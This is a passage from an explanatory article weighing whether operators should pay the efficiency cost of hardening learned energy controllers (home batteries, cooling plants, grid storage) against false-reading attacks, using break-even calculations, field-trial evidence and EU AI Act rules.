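These figures assume the most damaging attack that the researchers tried. Adversarial training helps less against weaker attacks and can make performance worse. On Walker2d, the adversarially trained controller scored lower than the standard one under three of the six attacks, including 1,944 versus 4,507 under the attack that changes the controller's behaviour most. If an operator expects only attacks like those three, adversarial training isn't worthwhile at any attack rate. The adversarially trained controller for the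 CityLearn battery also did worse than the standard one under ordinary gradient attacks.

### When attacks are rare

The same paper calls strong attacks comparatively rare in real applications. Suppose they fill 0.1% of the hours, or about nine hours a year, and the clean cost is 2 euros per hour. Hardening then has to avert

$$G = C\,\frac{1-p}{p} = 2 \times \frac{0.999}{0.001} \approx 2{,}000 \text{ euros}$$

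in every attacked hour. The two-price battery can lose at most 6 euros in an hour through bad trades. Hardening it therefore makes sense only if an attack could also damage something much more valuable, such as the battery itself or the grid around it.

Nobody knows the attack rate precisely, and the Polish attacks are weak evidence of it. Because the break-even rule is linear in $p$, an uncertain operator should use the average of the rates they consider possible, weighted by how likely each one is. A high rate can account for most of that average even if it is unlikely. An operator who thinks the rate is 90% likely to be 0.001% and 10% likely to be 1% should use about 0.1%, which is a hundred times the more likely rate.

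Hardening may also lower the attack rate, because attackers have less reason to spend months on a controller that hardly reacts to false readings. No energy experiment has measured this effect.

### What an average leaves out

A blackout harms many people who have no contract with the operator of the equipment that caused it. Hospitals, shops and households bear most of the losses, while the operator might face repairs, a fine and lost revenue. An operator who counts only their own losses in $G$ will harden the controller less than the public interest requires.

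Attackers also choose when to attack. In the two-price battery, an attacker who falsifies readings only in high-price hours costs the controller 6 euros per attacked hour, up from 3 in the earlier calculation. The break-even point falls from 40% of all hours to a third. Timing can matter much more on a power grid, because an error that is harmless at night may overload a line on a winter evening.

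Identical controllers can fail together. Suppose a company runs the same policy in 10,000 home batteries, and each battery has a 0.1% chance per day of being misled. If the failures are independent, about ten batteries fail on a typical day, and almost never more than thirty. If one false price feed can mislead them all, all 10,000 fail on the same day about once every 1,000 days. The average is ten failures per day in both cases, but if each failing battery switches from supplying 5 kW to drawing 5 kW, ten failures raise demand by 0.1 MW and 10,000 raise it by 100 MW.

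Using different policies in different homes might reduce this risk. In robot tests by Andam and colleagues, the strongest attacks against one hardened controller were mostly not the strongest against another. But the protection would be partial, since an attacker trained against one grid-switching agent also did severe damage to a second one.

In their guidance on industrial control, CISA and ASD's ACSC list cascading failure as a risk of AI because AI can link actions more tightly. They also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice.

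Grid operators already plan without probabilities under the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to withstand the failure of any single line, however unlikely. An operator could treat a learned controller similarly by setting the largest loss that a stated attack may cause, then choosing the controller that costs least in normal operation among those that stay within that limit. The operator would still have to decide which attacks to include, and including a very strong one could make every efficient controller fail the test.

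### The case against paying

The strongest argument against hardening is that it wastes energy whether or not an attack ever comes. Heating, ventilation and air conditioning cause about 15% of human greenhouse gas emissions and use around $1 trillion worth of energy a year, according to *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026). If learned controllers ran all of this equipment and hardening raised its energy use by 1%, it would add about $10 billion a year to energy costs. The extra emissions would also harm people outside the building, so counting harm to outsiders does not automatically favour robustness.

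A utility with a limited budget might avoid more harm by replacing default passwords and keeping its control network off the internet than by hardening its controller. Training a policy on false readings could not have prevented the damage in Poland, for example.

The main argument for giving up some normal performance is that the steady loss is small and predictable, so customers can absorb it, whereas a blackout may kill people. This is convincing for equipment that can destabilise a grid, but much weaker for an office cooling system, where a successful attack might make the building uncomfortable for an afternoon and raise the energy bill.

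### The margin over the fallback controller

The margin over the fallback controller is

$$M = J(\pi_{\text{standard}}) - J(\pi_{\text{fallback}})$$

where $J$ is clean performance. Robustness has to be paid for out of this margin. If the clean cost $C$ exceeds $M$, the hardened controller does worse than the fallback on ordinary days, and the operator could save the trouble of running a learned controller.

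In the household battery example, the standard controller saves 20% on ordinary days and loses 10% under attack, while the hardened one saves 16% on ordinary days and 8% under attack. If a timer saves the same amount whether or not anyone attacks, which of the three saves the most on average depends on how much the timer saves and the share of days with an attack.

| Savings from the timer | Standard controller is best | Hardened controller is best | Timer is best |
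|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Below 18% of days | Above 18% | Never |
| 12% | Below 18% | From 18% to 50% | Above 50% |
| 17% | Below 10% | Never | Above 10% |

If the timer saves more than about 14.5%, hardening is not the best choice at any attack rate. Spending a few days improving the timer could therefore settle whether hardening is worthwhile, with less work than months of adversarial training.

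CISA and ASD's ACSC give similar general advice. They say that before installing AI, operators should check whether an established technology already meets their needs, and compare the options on security, performance, complexity, cost and safety.

### How large is the margin in real buildings?

The cooling trials by Luo and colleagues offer some of the best evidence of how much energy a learned controller can save, about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The researchers alternated daily between the learned controller and the building's usual rules for three months. They discarded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Engineers had tuned the rules before the trials, so the savings over an untuned plant are probably larger.

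Nobody has measured how much normal performance these cooling controllers would lose if they were hardened against attacks. The closest figures in energy control come from the robust voltage controller described earlier, which lost between 4% and 12% more power than its standard version. The table shows how increases of that size in total energy use would affect the cooling savings.

| Site | Measured saving | With 4% more energy | With 12% more energy |
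|---|---|---|---|
| Lower saving | 9% | 5.4% | −1.9% |
| Higher saving | 13% | 9.5% | 2.6% |

A 10% increase in energy use would erase the savings at the first site, and a 15% increase would erase them at the second. Savings were smallest in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment ran close to its maximum and the controller had few choices. A hardened controller might have no advantage on the hottest afternoons, when a failure would do the most harm.

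The learned controller coped with some miscalibrated sensors without adversarial training. It retrained every day on the plant's data, so it could learn that a thermometer had drifted. A slow drift is much easier to learn than errors that an attacker keeps changing.

In the Indiana house described at the start, losing 4 points of normal performance would put the learned controller behind model predictive control, since its lead was 2.8 points and uncertain.

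Evidence from data centres is less direct. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that early learned controllers cut cooling costs by a low double-digit percentage against manually configured baselines. These baselines may be easy to beat, so the margin over a carefully tuned fallback could be smaller. The best-known case is Google's cooling system. Luo and colleagues, who include Google and DeepMind staff, say their algorithm resembles the one used there, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source.

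Field trials can also overstate the margin. Khabbazi and Kircher discuss 80 field demonstrations of advanced control in commercial buildings. In 46 of them (57%), the researchers controlled only part of the building, and in none of these did they explicitly account for heat flowing in from the other rooms when reporting savings. If the controller lets one room cool down in winter, the neighbouring rooms lose heat to it and need more heating.

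Khabbazi and Kircher simulated a building in Indiana during a five-day cold spell, with an advanced controller in a quarter of the floor area. Heating that quarter cost $8.34 instead of $10.17, an apparent saving of $1.83, or 18%. The rest of the building cost $1.21 more to heat, so the true saving was $0.62, about 1.5% of the whole bill. When prices change slowly, the ratio of the error to the true saving is

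$$e = \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ is how easily heat flows between the controlled room and its neighbours, and $\alpha_{10}$ how easily it flows between the room and the outdoors. Here the ratio is 2, so the true saving is about a third of the apparent one.

An operator who relied on the $1.83 figure might accept a hardened controller that added 60 cents to the building's bill, which would cancel nearly all of the actual saving. The clean cost can be overstated in the same way if hardening mainly keeps the controlled room warmer. Both the saving and the clean cost therefore need to be measured across the whole building. This error does not affect the trials by Luo and colleagues in the same way, because they measured the energy use of the whole chiller plant.

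### Do any rules set a number?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the joint government guidance specifies how much robustness a controller needs or how much efficiency an operator may give up for it.

Article 15 of the AI Act, available on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers have to declare accuracy levels and the metrics they used. Where appropriate, they also have to take measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Backup or fail-safe plans can provide robustness, so a tested fallback controller could count towards compliance. The article doesn't set benchmarks or measurement methods, but it requires the Commission to encourage their development.

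These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national assessment bodies. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III, which include electricity and heating supply, now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Omnibus also lets some high-risk systems meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the EU's separate law on the security of digital products.

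Many energy controllers may not fall under Article 15. Annex III covers AI that serves as a *safety component* in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Under the Omnibus preamble, a system intended solely for performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience does not have a safety function. A home battery controller that only lowers the bill fits that description.

In the examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, while one that forecasts demand or warns the control room of a likely outage is not. None of the electricity or heating examples is a learned controller that directly operates batteries, voltage equipment or switches, so the status of such a controller remains unclear.

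How much normal performance is worth giving up may depend on the potential consequences of a failure. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as a safety component if its purpose is safety, or if its malfunction would endanger health, safety or property. A storage controller designed purely to earn money could qualify because of the harm a malfunction would cause. But McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the infrastructure category as narrow, with several conditions that a system must meet together.

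The voluntary guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC sets no target for performance under attack. Its only performance targets, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, appear in a fictional example about predicting generator failures. The agencies advise operators to set thresholds below which the equipment returns to conventional control, to test AI away from live equipment before using it, and to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events. They also note that current AI standards mostly suit office computing, not industrial control.

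An operator therefore has to decide which attacks to prepare for, how much loss to accept under them, and how much normal performance to give up for that protection.

### A home battery

For the household with the €1,500 annual bill, hardening the controller costs about €60 in a year without attacks. On a day with an attack, it saves about 74 cents, or 18% of the average daily bill. The household would need about 66 attack days a year to break even, so it should keep the standard controller. Broda-Milian and colleagues also advise against adversarial training for homes.

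The household can take cheaper precautions. Limiting how often the battery may charge each day costs almost nothing, and restricting the controller to a list of 20 actions reduced its performance only slightly in the CityLearn tests. If a timer's savings come within a few percentage points of the learned controller's, the timer is the simplest choice.

If the company that supplies the controller runs 100,000 of these batteries at 5 kW each, one false price feed could turn 500 MW of supply into 500 MW of demand. Hardening every controller would cost the company's customers €6 million a year in lost savings. The company could first use each battery's electronics to limit how quickly it can reverse, and add a random delay in each home, so that the batteries don't all switch at once. It would then need to harden the controllers only if tests showed that a dangerous swing was still possible.

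### A large storage plant

Suppose a grid-scale battery earns €6 million a year with a standard learned controller, €5.8 million with a hardened one and €5.5 million with the fallback, a conventional optimiser. The standard controller earns €500,000 more than the fallback, and hardening reduces that advantage by €200,000.

Suppose that on a day with an attack, the standard controller loses €16,000 and the hardened one earns €8,000, a difference of €24,000. Attacks would have to occur on about eight days a year for hardening to pay for itself through trading alone. Operators would surely notice attacks that frequent and disconnect the controller, so trading losses alone don't justify the expense.

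The answer could change if an attack timed for a winter evening, when supply is tight, contributed to a blackout. If the blackout cost society €50 million, hardening at €200,000 a year would break even by preventing one every 250 years. An operator that bore only €5 million of that cost would break even only if hardening prevented one every 25 years. A regulator and an operator could therefore agree on every probability and still make different choices, unless the operator were liable for more of the damage.

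The operator should price the alternatives before hardening the controller. Duplicate meters, authenticated messages and a fixed limit on how fast the plant can reverse its output are affordable at a single large site, and they would not interfere with the efficient policy on most days. If they reduce the chance of a blackout enough, hardening would prevent only the remaining trading losses, and the plant can keep the standard controller.

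If a dangerous attack still gets through in testing, the hardened controller is the better choice as long as its clean cost stays below €500,000 and it withstands the attacks at least as well as the optimiser. If its clean cost is above that amount, the operator should run the optimiser, provided it passes the same tests.
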